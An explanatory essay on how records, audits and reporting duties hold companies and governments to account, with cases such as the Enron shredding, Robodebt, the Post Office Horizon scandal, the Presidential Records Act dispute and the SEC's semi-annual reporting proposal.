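# Record-keeping and audit as accountability tools for corporations and states

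## How records and audits make an organisation answerable

Records and audits let people outside an organisation find out what it did and hold it to account. A record is information that someone created or received in the course of an activity and kept as evidence of it, such as an invoice, the minutes of a meeting or a line in a ledger. In an audit, someone who is not responsible for the claims or conduct being examined systematically checks them against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A reporting duty, which usually comes between the two, is a legal obligation to tell a regulator or the public specified facts at set times or after a set event. Shareholders rely on these tools when they read a company's annual accounts, as do members of parliament when they ask a ministry how it spent its money. Auditing has spread well beyond finance, to schools and hospitals for example, and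 in 1994 the accounting scholar Michael Power criticised its growth as an "audit explosion".

### What accountability means

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it to Norman England. In 1085 William I made all property holders render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. The relationship has since reversed, and citizens now expect the authorities to account to them.

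Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complains that people now use "accountability" for almost anything admirable in government. He proposes a narrower meaning that one can check against the facts. He defines it as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or a whole organisation. The forum can be a minister, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

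A press release fails this test, because nobody gets to question the person behind it. So does a website full of open data. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability and no more, since publication alone does not bring scrutiny by any particular forum. Public consultation falls outside too, because it comes before a decision and accountability looks back at one. (Officials who expect hard questions afterwards do tend to adjust beforehand, which is a good part of the benefit.)

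Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens insists that sanctions must at least be possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He deliberately chose the mild word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries win redress for people without being able to punish anyone, and bad publicity can end a career without any statute. That seems to describe accurately how officials are harmed in practice, but if bad publicity counts, nearly any body that journalists write about can claim to be accountable, which makes the definition somewhat less precise than Bovens wanted.

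Most public bodies answer to several forums at once, such as courts, parliaments and professional associations, which judge the same conduct by different criteria. These forums face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people handle a policy that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, and an organisation's conduct often results from "the interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, blame the person at the top, blame every member, or try to assign each individual a fair share of the blame. Bovens finds this last approach the most morally defensible. It also depends most on records, because someone has to show who signed what, and when.

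### One payment, from act to consequence

An organisation becomes answerable through a series of steps. Suppose a town council pays a contractor £48,000 to resurface a car park. Someone records the payment, the council reports it, an auditor checks the report against the records, a forum judges the council's conduct, and consequences follow.

A council officer orders £48,000 of resurfacing work and later approves the payment. The file holds the quotation, the signed order, a note that the new surface has been laid, the invoice, the approval and the bank entry. At the end of the year the treasurer publishes accounts that include the £48,000 in a single line for roads and parking. An auditor, who cannot check every payment, draws a sample that includes this one. She traces it from the accounts back to the ledger, the invoice and the order, and may go to look at the tarmac. Suppose she finds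 that only one firm quoted, although the council's rules require three quotations, and that the officer's brother owns the firm. She reports this to the councillors, who call the officer in, hear his explanation and decide whether they believe it. They may then try to recover the money, discipline him, tighten the rules on approval or hand the file to the police.

Accountability fails when any one of these links is missing. Without the file, the auditor has only a bank entry and someone's explanation, so she cannot tell theft from bad filing. If the file exists but the council publishes no accounts, residents do not know there is anything to ask about. If the council publishes accounts but nobody audits them, residents have to take the treasurer's word. An audit report changes nothing if no councillor reads it, or if it leads to an angry meeting but the same officer goes on approving his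 brother's invoices.

In Genoa in 1340, the city's treasurers could make no payment without a document written by the chancellor, signed by a notary and bearing three seals, one of them the doge's, as Kuter, Gurskaya and Gurskii (2025) describe in *Genoa 1340, Double Entry, and 'Gold Coasting'*. Athens had trouble at a later stage, when jurors judged officials' conduct. In a speech available in translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, the orator Aeschines complained that corrupt officials used to arrange votes of thanks for themselves well before their accounts were due. He said that accusers and jurors were then too embarrassed to act, and that men caught stealing public funds were acquitted. Aeschines was attacking a proposal to honour his enemy Demosthenes, so he had reason to exaggerate, but the tactic he described is plausible.

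Enforcement, the last step in accountability, is often weak by design. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them. Instead, parliament has to press the minister, who has to press the agency.

Outsiders sometimes make up for failures in formal oversight. A whistleblower can reveal what a missing report should have covered, and a newspaper can investigate when a committee does not. But this takes luck, and whistleblowers also need documents to be believed.

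### What insiders know and outsiders do not

The council's residents need records and audits because the officer knows things that they do not. Bovens describes parliamentary government as a series of delegations, from voters to representatives to ministers to civil servants. Social scientists call the party that delegates the principal and the party that acts for it the agent. In a company, the shareholders are the principal and the directors are the agent. The agent sees the work every day, while the principal mostly sees what the agent reports. A court has much the same trouble learning the facts, although it is not a principal, because it has delegated nothing to the official in front of it.

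Agents also have reasons to distort what they report, since a director's bonus may depend on the profit figure and a minister's job on hospital waiting times. Some resort to forgery. The City of Glasgow Bank hid massive losses behind false balance sheets until it collapsed in 1878, according to *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a history that forms part of a British investigation into the audit market. But managers who want to look good do not always need to lie if the rules leave them enough room. The same history connects two cases from the 1960s with the wide variation in accounting practices that companies could then use. Rolls Razor, a maker of washing machines, went into liquidation with liabilities of about £3.2 million, although its last accounts had shown net assets of about £1.6 million and a profit of £400,000. Associated Electrical Industries, fighting off a takeover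 by its rival GEC in 1967, forecast a profit of £10 million for the current year, but after GEC took control, the result turned out to be a loss of £4.5 million.

Investors who cannot tell sound accounts from falsified ones will discount both. This hurts honest managers and gives a well-run company some reason to buy an audit even where no law requires one.

An audit narrows the gap between what insiders and outsiders know but doesn't close it, because auditors get much of their information from insiders. In the Kingston Cotton Mill case of 1896, the auditors had accepted a trusted manager's false figures for the stock in hand. Lord Justice Lopes described an auditor as "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and the English judges cleared the auditors because they had taken reasonable care and had no reason to be suspicious.

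### Who audits, and what the audit asks

INTOSAI's *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019), the common standard of the world's national audit offices, identifies at least three parties to a public-sector audit: the auditor, the party responsible for the matter under audit, and the intended users of the report. This description broadly fits private audits too, and much depends on how close the auditor is to the other two parties.

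Internal auditors work for the body they check and report to its managers or its board. They know where the files are and can look all year round, but the people they report to can set their findings aside, and outsiders seldom see them. A regulator's inspectors come from outside and have legal powers, typically to enter premises, demand documents and start proceedings that may end in a fine. They check compliance with the law on the state's behalf, but a regulator rarely has enough inspectors to visit often. A third-party auditor, such as the accounting firm that signs a listed company's accounts, is separate from the audited body, its customers and the regulator. Outsiders give weight to the firm's opinion because it is supposed to have no stake in the result, though the company usually pays its fee, which casts some doubt on this.

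States also audit themselves. A supreme audit institution, a country's highest public auditor, is part of the state but separate from the departments it examines, and has a legal mandate meant to keep it independent. In some countries it is a court with authority over the officials who handle public money. These courts have some of the power to impose consequences that Bovens finds missing in many audit offices.

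INTOSAI sorts public audits into three types, and the car park can illustrate each. A financial auditor would check whether the council's accounts state the £48,000 correctly, as part of checking that they are free of material misstatement, meaning fraud or error large enough to change a reader's decision. A compliance auditor would check whether the officer followed the rules on quotations, signatures and budgets. A performance auditor would look at economy, efficiency and effectiveness: what the council paid, how long the surface lasted, and whether the car park needed it. The same payment can satisfy some auditors and not others. Only the performance auditor would object, for example, if the council recorded the money correctly and spent it lawfully on a car park that nobody uses.

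The audits also differ in who makes the first claim. In a financial audit, the audited body prepares its own statements and the auditor gathers evidence on them, which INTOSAI calls an attestation engagement. In a performance audit, the auditor normally chooses the subject and the criteria and does the measuring, which INTOSAI calls direct reporting. Compliance audits can take either form. Direct reporting gives the auditor more freedom to investigate problems wherever they are, while attestation keeps her closer to a statement whose scope has already been set by its author or by the reporting rules.

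Records and audits do not provide certainty. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, says that the accounts present a true and fair view. Limited assurance is much weaker. The auditor says only that nothing came to her attention during her checks to suggest that something was wrong.

### From Athens to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In the fourth century BC, Athenians who had held public office had to undergo an audit when their year ended. Aristotle, in *The Athenian Constitution*, describes ten auditors, with ten assistants, who took accounts from every former official. An embezzler had to repay tenfold. Efstathiou reconstructs the steps in *Euthyna procedure in 4th c. Athens*. The auditors first checked the accounts for embezzlement and bribes, then brought the official before a jury, where a herald invited accusations even if the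 accounts were clean. Next, ten examiners, one for each tribe, sat in the marketplace for three days (some scholars read thirty in the damaged papyrus) and took written complaints about the official's conduct, each with a proposed penalty. An examiner who found a case to answer sent it on towards the courts, and the jurors' verdict was final. Aeschines says in one of his speeches that the official could not leave the country or dispose of his property by will until the audit was over. Even a man who had handled no public money had to file a statement saying so.

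Medieval Italian bankers made records easier to check by using double-entry bookkeeping. A clerk enters each transaction twice, as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, with each entry referring to the other, so anyone who alters one side leaves a mismatch that a later reader can find. Sangster, in *The emergence of double entry bookkeeping*, identifies such pairs in four surviving pages of a Florentine bank's ledger from a fair at Bologna in 1211. He thinks the bankers wanted evidence, because good coin was scarce, trade ran on credit, and several legal systems made demands about proof. His earlier *The Genesis of Double Entry Bookkeeping* stressed the bankers' duty to account to their guild. The economist Basil Yamey, by contrast, had long argued that the method only became useful with the joint stock companies of the nineteenth century, which needed figures for overall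 performance. Four pages cannot settle anyone's motives, but on both of Sangster's explanations the bankers were writing for a forum that might doubt them. Genoa had ordered the bankers' method for its own books by 1327, after frauds in the city's revenues. The city's ledger of 1340, as Kuter and colleagues show, has no cash account. It tracks what each treasurer owed the city, and the treasurers had to hand over to successors after a year.

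Company audit began as a remedy for fraud. In 1844 a British parliamentary committee under William Gladstone argued that regular, published and audited accounts would expose mismanaged companies, and Parliament made audits compulsory that year. The rules did little good because they didn't ensure that auditors were competent or independent. *Development of the statutory financial audit* recounts that a more laissez-faire Parliament made audits optional in 1856. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868* was stricter, requiring railways to print half-yearly accounts in a uniform format and submit them to their auditors, with a penalty of up to £5 for each day of default. Parliament made audits compulsory again for most companies in 1900. It had already extended audit to the government in 1866, when it created a Comptroller and Auditor General to examine the departments' yearly accounts for the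 House of Commons. In the United States, after the crash of 1929, the Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering new securities to the public to disclose their finances in statements certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required regular reports from companies listed on the exchanges and created a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to receive them.

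Companies that train the most capable AI models have become candidates for similar record-keeping and audit requirements because they, too, have information that outsiders lack. They run most of the tests, keep the logs and decide what to publish while competing for customers and investors. The people whom a failure might harm see little beyond the finished product. Lawmakers have begun to require these companies to report some information and are debating audits.

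## Keeping records that can serve as evidence

The auditor in the car park example can trace £48,000 back to a signed order only because somebody kept the order. No organisation can keep everything, so each has to decide in advance what to record, who looks after the records, how long to keep them, and who may destroy them.

### Deciding what to keep

Records managers usually start with the organisation's activities. For each one, they ask which decisions someone might later question, what the law requires, and what could happen if the organisation had no answer. A council, for example, needs evidence of every contract it signs but very little about how it chose refreshments for a meeting. Records managers also set deadlines for filing, so that an officer files a quotation on the day it arrives and an approval before the council pays.

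A retention schedule is a table that lists, for each class of record, who keeps it, for how long, what event starts that period and what happens to the record when it ends. An English council might keep a car park contract for six years after it ends, because the law generally allows six years to sue over an ordinary contract. It might send the minutes of its meetings to an archive to be kept permanently.

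When a record's retention period ends, the person who made it should not be able to destroy it alone. A records manager checks that nobody still needs it, the department agrees, and the organisation notes what it destroyed, when and under which rule. With that note, a later reader can tell routine disposal from a cover-up. Organisations have respectable reasons to dispose of records, since storage costs money and European data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A less respectable reason is to prevent opponents in lawsuits from using them.

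### Four qualities of a good record

ISO 15489 is the international standard for records management. The contents list in Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1:2017* (2017), the Australian edition, names four characteristics of an authoritative record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and "useability".

A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and the named person made or sent it at the stated time. The invoice in the car park file is authentic if the contractor issued it, and a forgery if the council officer typed it himself. A record is reliable if readers can trust it as a full and accurate account of what happened. A note confirming that the new surface was laid is reliable if an engineer wrote it after looking at the tarmac. If the officer signed such a note without leaving his desk, it is authentic but unreliable.

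A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered. It loses that integrity if someone removes the second page of a quotation or changes £38,000 to £48,000. A record is usable if people can find, open and understand it within a reasonable time, which they cannot do if it sits in an unlabelled box among four thousand others. ISO (2016) notes that all four qualities depend on metadata, which is stored with the record and shows who made it, when and in which system.

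### Why a false entry needs a second one

Double-entry bookkeeping helps protect the integrity of accounts by requiring the debits and credits for each transaction to be equal. Suppose a customer who owes a shop £300 pays in cash, and the clerk steals £100 of it. An honest clerk would debit the cash account by £300, because the shop has more cash, and credit the customer's account by £300, because the customer owes less. The thief wants the cash account to match the £200 left in the till.

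| What the clerk writes | Debits | Credits | What a reader can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Cash £300 | Customer £300 | Nothing wrong |
| One false entry | Cash £200 | Customer £300 | Debits and credits differ by £100 |
| A second false entry, in the customer's account | Cash £200 | Customer £200 | The customer still appears to owe £100 |
| A second false entry, under repairs | Cash £200, repairs £100 | Customer £300 | A repair with no invoice and no repairer |

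Each way of restoring the balance requires a second false entry that somebody else can check. The customer will protest when a demand for £100 arrives, and an auditor may ask who did the repair. The method is much weaker against a transaction that nobody records. If the clerk pockets the money from a cash sale and writes nothing, the books still balance, and only a stock count or a numbered till roll will reveal the loss. The method also gives little protection when the same person, or the same faulty program, writes both sides.

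### Records made at the time, and legal holds

If only one firm quoted for a car park, an auditor will want to know why. It would help the officer who sought the quotes if he had written a note in March recording that he phoned two other firms and both were too busy to bid. The same note written in November, after the auditor's question, would be much weaker evidence. In March he remembered the calls, and he had less reason to slant his account because he didn't know what anyone would dispute. The auditor could also check the note against other people's records from the same week, such as a phone bill.

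American courts apply this reasoning when they admit business records despite the general rule against hearsay. Someone with knowledge must have supplied the information at or near the time of the event, and the business must make such records as a regular practice. A late note has some value if its author dates it honestly, but backdating it falsifies the record, and metadata often reveals the false date.

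Once a dispute is in sight, staff who follow a retention schedule may destroy evidence. A legal hold is an instruction to suspend the destruction of anything relevant to an expected lawsuit or investigation. The organisation's lawyers identify the people likely to have such material, tell them in writing to keep it, and have technicians switch off automatic deletion. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be months before it is served with court papers.

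Judge Shira Scheindlin set out much of the modern practice for preserving evidence in a discrimination suit that Laura Zubulake brought against the bank UBS. Some UBS employees had deleted relevant emails despite lawyers' instructions to keep them. In 2005 the judge told the jurors that they could infer that the missing emails would have hurt the bank, and they awarded Zubulake about $29 million. Since 2015, the federal rules have allowed judges to give that instruction about lost electronic information only if the party that lost it intended to deprive its opponent of its use.

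### Destroying the file

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron, an energy company whose accounts concealed large debts. In October 2001, as Enron's troubles became public, an Andersen lawyer reminded colleagues of the firm's document policy. On 23 October, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had begun an informal inquiry, the partner in charge of the Enron audit told his team to follow the policy. They shredded paper and deleted files until 9 November, the day after the SEC served the firm with a subpoena. The policy required a legal hold, which barred staff from destroying relevant material once someone threatened litigation, but the firm failed to apply it.

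The timing of Andersen's shredding made it suspicious. Steady shredding over several years would have drawn little attention, but Andersen's shredding increased suddenly between the first signs of an inquiry and the arrival of the subpoena.

A jury convicted Arthur Andersen in 2002 of corruptly persuading its staff to withhold or destroy documents. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict even if the people at Andersen honestly believed they were acting lawfully, and had not required a link between the shredding and a particular proceeding. The justices did not find that the shredding was innocent, but they accepted that companies commonly have document retention policies meant partly to keep information from others, including the government. The ruling came too late to help Andersen, which had stopped auditing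 public companies in 2002.

Congress had by then passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made it a crime, with up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify a record with intent to obstruct a federal investigation. The offence covers acts in contemplation of an investigation that has not begun, which removes much of the uncertainty about when destroying records becomes a crime. The Act also required auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for five years, and the SEC extended this to seven. Under the SEC's rule, auditors must keep significant material that contradicts their final conclusions as well as material that supports them. This requirement is sensible because a firm worried about scrutiny has the most reason to discard the contradictory material.

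### Moving the conversation elsewhere

Staff can avoid leaving evidence, without destroying any, by conducting business on channels their employer does not record. American brokers must keep business communications for at least three years, and from 2021 regulators fined dozens of firms whose employees had discussed business on WhatsApp, iMessage and similar services without the firms keeping the messages. The law firm Seward & Kissel (2024) noted that in one round of settlements, the senior people who should have enforced the rule had used such services too.

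According to Finance Magnates, a trade news site, the campaign began with a $200 million fine on JPMorgan in December 2021, followed by $1.1 billion in fines on 16 firms in 2022, and the combined total has passed $2 billion. One of twelve firms in a later $63 million round paid much less because it had reported itself, according to A-Team Insight's *SEC Penalizes Twelve Firms for Recordkeeping Lapses*.

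Evasion of record-keeping is hard to detect from the archive itself, which may look tidy. An investigator is more likely to notice gaps, such as very few records of a deal that clearly kept everyone busy, or an email thread that ends with a suggestion to continue by text. The rest of the conversation may be on the other party's phone.

The SEC has since changed its position on the fines, though firms must still keep the messages. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC during the campaign, defended the cases, arguing that books and records help firms control their own risks. His successor, Paul Atkins, complained that some record-keeping cases "consumed excessive Commission resources not commensurate with any measure of investor harm", in a speech quoted in ThinkAdvisor's *6 must know tips for compliant texting* (2025). By then the SEC was imposing fines much less often. In May 2026 Atkins called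 the earlier campaign "exactly how regulators should not act", according to The Bond Buyer's *SEC's Atkins criticizes off-channel comms enforcement* (2026).

Atkins has a point about proportion, because many of these settlements punished missing records without alleging fraud. But investor harm is an awkward test here, because nobody can measure what the missing messages concealed, and a firm with something to hide would benefit most if the regulator waited for proof. The fines seem to have changed behaviour. Law360's *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* reports that the campaign raised firms' compliance efforts.

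### Leaving the advice in draft

Officials can also avoid creating the awkward record. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used computers to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. The government demanded money back unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

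Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that the law did not permit this use of averaging. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, sent the department draft advice that was also unfavourable. The department never had it finalised, and the scheme ran for more than another year before the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2023 a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, criticised the practice of leaving unwelcome legal advice in draft. By then the government had agreed to repay or cancel well over a billion dollars of debts.

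The draft eventually served as evidence, but because it was not final, officials could treat the legal question as still open. An auditor who asks only for final documents will miss this failure, because the sign of it is a chain of records that stops too early, such as a request for advice and a lawyer's draft with no final opinion and no note of why nobody wanted one.

### Trusting the computer

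Horizon, the accounting system that the UK Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, produced many records, and many of them were wrong. It reported shortfalls that had not occurred, and the Post Office prosecuted the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran the branches, for theft and false accounting. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that courts convicted more than 900 of them between 1999 and 2015, against 90 in the previous eleven years, a rise from about eight a year to more than fifty. Such a sharp rise after the introduction of a new computer system was a reason to suspect the system, but the Post Office continued to blame the sub-postmasters for years.

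Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer's output had to show that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant who can show that the software may have malfunctioned shifts the burden back to the prosecution.

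Sub-postmasters could rarely get that far, because others held the evidence of faults. The Post Office knew of bugs that a user could not have seen and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. The Post Office had also argued for the change in the law. The article cites the barrister Paul Marshall's view that the reform rested on the fallacy that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or the operator's own fault. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls, and that staff at Fujitsu, its supplier, could alter branch data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The records had therefore lacked both reliability and integrity.

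Reform has moved slowly. In 2022 a minister said there were "no plans to review the presumption" (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). A later government asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025 and promised to summarise the responses "in due course". In a March 2026 exchange about enforcement cameras and similar technology, the courts minister said only that the rules on admissibility remained "under review" (Hansard, *Automated Enforcement Technology*, 2026).

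Requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could badly slow cases involving thousands of digital documents. The government therefore suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding what a device merely captures, such as texts and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings, which seems doubtful, since the device calculates the number. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* adds that no change to the presumption would stop a party that is prepared to mislead the court. That is true, but a party that had to prove its system worked would at least have to produce evidence the defence could examine.

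*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) describes a draft US federal rule that would put more of the burden on whoever offers machine-generated evidence. Such evidence, if offered without an expert witness, would have to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony.

Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute in 2024. The government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Some claims now fail because records are missing, and ministers have had to create a special process for shortfalls with incomplete records. The problem is worse for people whom the Post Office prosecuted over Capture, an earlier system from the 1990s. One peer told the House of Lords that nobody could expect them to have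 kept documents for over 25 years, as Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals*. A six-year retention period that suits contract disputes is too short for injustices that take twenty years to come to light.

### What states must write down, and who may read it

People often confuse two kinds of law that govern public records. Freedom-of-information law gives outsiders a right to request existing records, while a duty to document requires officials to create them. Without that duty, an official can lawfully defeat a request by having written nothing down.

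Even when a record exists, requesting it may achieve little. The US Justice Department wrote a memo on whether President Trump could legally accept a jumbo jet from Qatar. A press freedom group requested the memo, was told that processing would take 620 days, and sued. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that in November 2026 the department refused to release any of it, citing the confidentiality of advice to the president. Still, the group knows the memo exists, and a court can rule on the refusal.

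American federal agencies have had record-keeping duties under statute since 1950, but for some time presidents still owned their papers. When Richard Nixon left office, he made an agreement that would have allowed his Oval Office tapes to be destroyed eventually. Congress seized the material, and in 1978 it passed the Presidential Records Act, which made future presidents' official records public property. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) sets out the act's terms. A president must ensure that his decisions and deliberations are "adequately documented", and may destroy records only in narrow circumstances. He controls the records while in office, and they then pass to the National Archives. The public must wait five years for access, or up to twelve for some categories, and a president or former president can still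 claim privilege after that.

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department declared the whole Presidential Records Act unconstitutional, arguing that Congress has no power to regulate a president's papers and that the Act intrudes on his independence. The Congressional Research Service notes that in 1977 the Supreme Court upheld the seizure of Nixon's records, and that the department did not address Congress's power to make rules for federal property. On 20 May Judge John Bates found the Act "likely constitutional" and saw a substantial risk that records were not being preserved, according to The Standing's *DOJ opinion declares Presidential Records Act unconstitutional* (2026). He ordered most White House staff to comply. The government appealed, and at the hearing on 16 October the judges pressed its lawyer to identify a limit on the president's authority over his papers, as Foretek (2026) reports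 in *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*.

### Whether officials write less when they must keep it

The administration also argues that keeping all these records could deter advisers from speaking honestly to the president, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), a report from the broadcaster NPR. This old objection has some merit, because people do write differently when they expect strangers to read their words. Tony Blair, whose government introduced freedom of information in Britain, later called himself a fool for doing so, partly because he thought it inhibited frank discussion.

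Evidence for the effect is thin. In a 2010 book on British central government, Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover found little sign that the freedom-of-information law had made officials record less. However, unwritten memos can't be counted, and officials who have stopped taking notes have reason to deny it. The bankers who used WhatsApp show that people with a duty to keep records do sometimes move their conversations to unrecorded channels, though convenience explains some of that.

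The objection is strongest against early disclosure. An adviser may have much more reason to fear seeing her doubts in next week's newspaper than to fear a historian reading them in twelve years. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer and former White House official, is critical of the Act but believes Congress could probably pass a "thoughtful" preservation law, according to the NPR report. He objects to the provisions on access by Congress and the public. That suggests keeping the duty to record strict and debating how long to wait before outsiders may read the records.

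When officials don't write things down, the government also loses information it may need later. John Bellinger, a legal adviser on George W. Bush's National Security Council, recalls that he and his colleagues sometimes asked for Bill Clinton's papers to find out what Clinton and foreign leaders had said to each other. He says those papers were often the only record.

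## Deciding what must be reported, to whom and how fast

A reporting duty requires an organisation to disclose information whether or not anyone has asked, whereas a freedom-of-information request helps only people who already suspect there is something to find. The drafters of a reporting duty must decide what triggers a report, who receives it, how serious a matter must be, how soon the report is due, what the penalty is for not reporting, and how far to protect those who report. Three American schemes differ widely on these points, and one of them, which covers aviation, is voluntary.

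| | Listed companies | Toxics Release Inventory | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | End of a quarter or year; specified events | End of the calendar year | An error or hazard that someone noticed |
| Recipient | The public | The public | NASA, which removes names before sharing |
| Usual threshold | Importance to investors | Ten employees, and 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical made or processed, or 10,000 used | None |
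| Deadline | 40 to 90 days after the period; four business days for most events | 1 July of the next year | Ten days, to qualify for protection |
| Cost of silence | Fines, lawsuits, delisting | Daily fines | Loss of protection |
| Protection | Little | Trade secrets only | No fine or suspension for many honest mistakes |

Periodic reports are due on known dates, so readers notice when one is missing. They also let readers compare companies, but the news in them may be months old. Listed companies therefore also file event-driven reports on Form 8-K, for example when they change auditors or go bankrupt. An outsider who sees no Form 8-K cannot tell whether there was no event to report or the company failed to report one.

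A deadline means little until the rule says when the clock starts. Since December 2023, most listed companies hit by a cyberattack have had four business days to disclose it, counted from the day they decide that it is material. That is realistic, because a company rarely knows on the first day what the intruders took, but it gives the company some control over the clock, even though the rule forbids unreasonable delay. The aviation scheme's ten days run from the violation, or from when the person knew or should have known of it, which is harder to stretch. (Laws on reporting AI incidents involve the same choice.)

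Thresholds can also be too low. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury in confidence. They risk heavy penalties for missing one but almost none for reporting an innocent customer. In 2023, banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million of these reports. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, makes a similar complaint about company filings in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Trump’s sheriff of Wall Street said in his address* (2026), calling an 80-page section on risks "crazy". He has a point, but companies write those pages largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, so looser SEC rules may not shorten them much.

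### Two reports a year or four

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting domestic public companies replace their three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q with one half-yearly report. They would still file an annual report. A company would choose once a year by ticking a box and could not change its choice mid-year, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). The half-yearly report would be due within 40 or 45 days, depending on the type of company.

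Supporters of half-yearly reporting say that quarterly reporting makes managers focus on the next set of results and neglect long-term investment. The Long-Term Stock Exchange made this argument when it petitioned for the change in 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Quarterly Versus Semi-Annual Reporting* (2025). The SEC estimates that replacing three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report would cut a company's average yearly cost for these reports from about $330,000 to $132,000. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins also wants more companies to list, and notes that American exchanges have about 4,700 today, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026).

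The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), whose members include large pension funds, opposes the plan. In its *Comment Letter on the SEC’s Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026), CII predicts that share prices would swing more as investors guessed at results, and doubts that quarterly reports deter companies from listing. Other critics worry about insider trading, since managers would hold undisclosed information for longer. Four Wharton professors think the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

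The SEC's estimates give some support to that criticism. An economic analysis from MFA (2026), a trade body for investment funds, lists the proposal's estimated benefits as $394 million a year and its costs as $159 million. The benefits almost exactly match what 1,200 companies would save by dropping three quarterly reports, and the costs almost exactly match what they would spend on preparing one half-yearly report. The $159 million therefore appears to cover only paperwork and to exclude any losses to investors from having less information.

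Research is divided on whether frequent reporting encourages short-termism. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam studied American companies that began reporting more often between 1950 and 1970, and found that these companies then invested substantially less. Britain required quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014, and fewer than a tenth of companies had stopped issuing them by the end of 2015. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal found that neither introducing nor dropping the requirement had a clear effect on investment. However, British updates could be mostly narrative, so they were less burdensome than Form 10-Q.

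Roland (2026) reports that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original public comment letters opposed the plan as of 8 August. The count comes from Zach (2026), in *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker*, who had an AI model classify each letter three times under different instructions and took the majority answer. The letters don't measure public opinion as a poll would, because people who object have more reason to write, and individuals sent about three-quarters of the letters Zach had sorted by author in an early count.

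Most large and medium-sized companies would probably keep reporting quarterly because investors expect it and loan agreements often require it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*. Small companies, for which $198,000 matters more, are the most likely to switch. Fewer analysts follow them, so their investors depend more on the reports.

The change would also affect the checks made when a company sells securities. The company's auditor often gives the underwriters limited assurance that certain figures have not worsened since the last accounts. Current standards allow this only for dates less than 135 days after the end of the last period the auditor audited or reviewed. If a company reported half-yearly, up to 274 days could pass between 30 June and its annual report. Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026) explains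 that the audit regulator therefore proposed in November 2026 to relax the limit. By mid-November, the SEC had not adopted its own proposal.

### Publishing a factory's pollution

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The next year a leak at a sister plant in West Virginia sent more than a hundred people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the chemicals that each covered plant releases into the air, water and land. This part of the law required plants to disclose their releases but not to reduce them.

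Some companies promised cuts anyway. In 1988, as the first reports came due, Monsanto's chief executive pledged to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years. Between 1988 and 1999, manufacturers' reported releases of the chemicals that were on the list throughout that period fell by about 45%.

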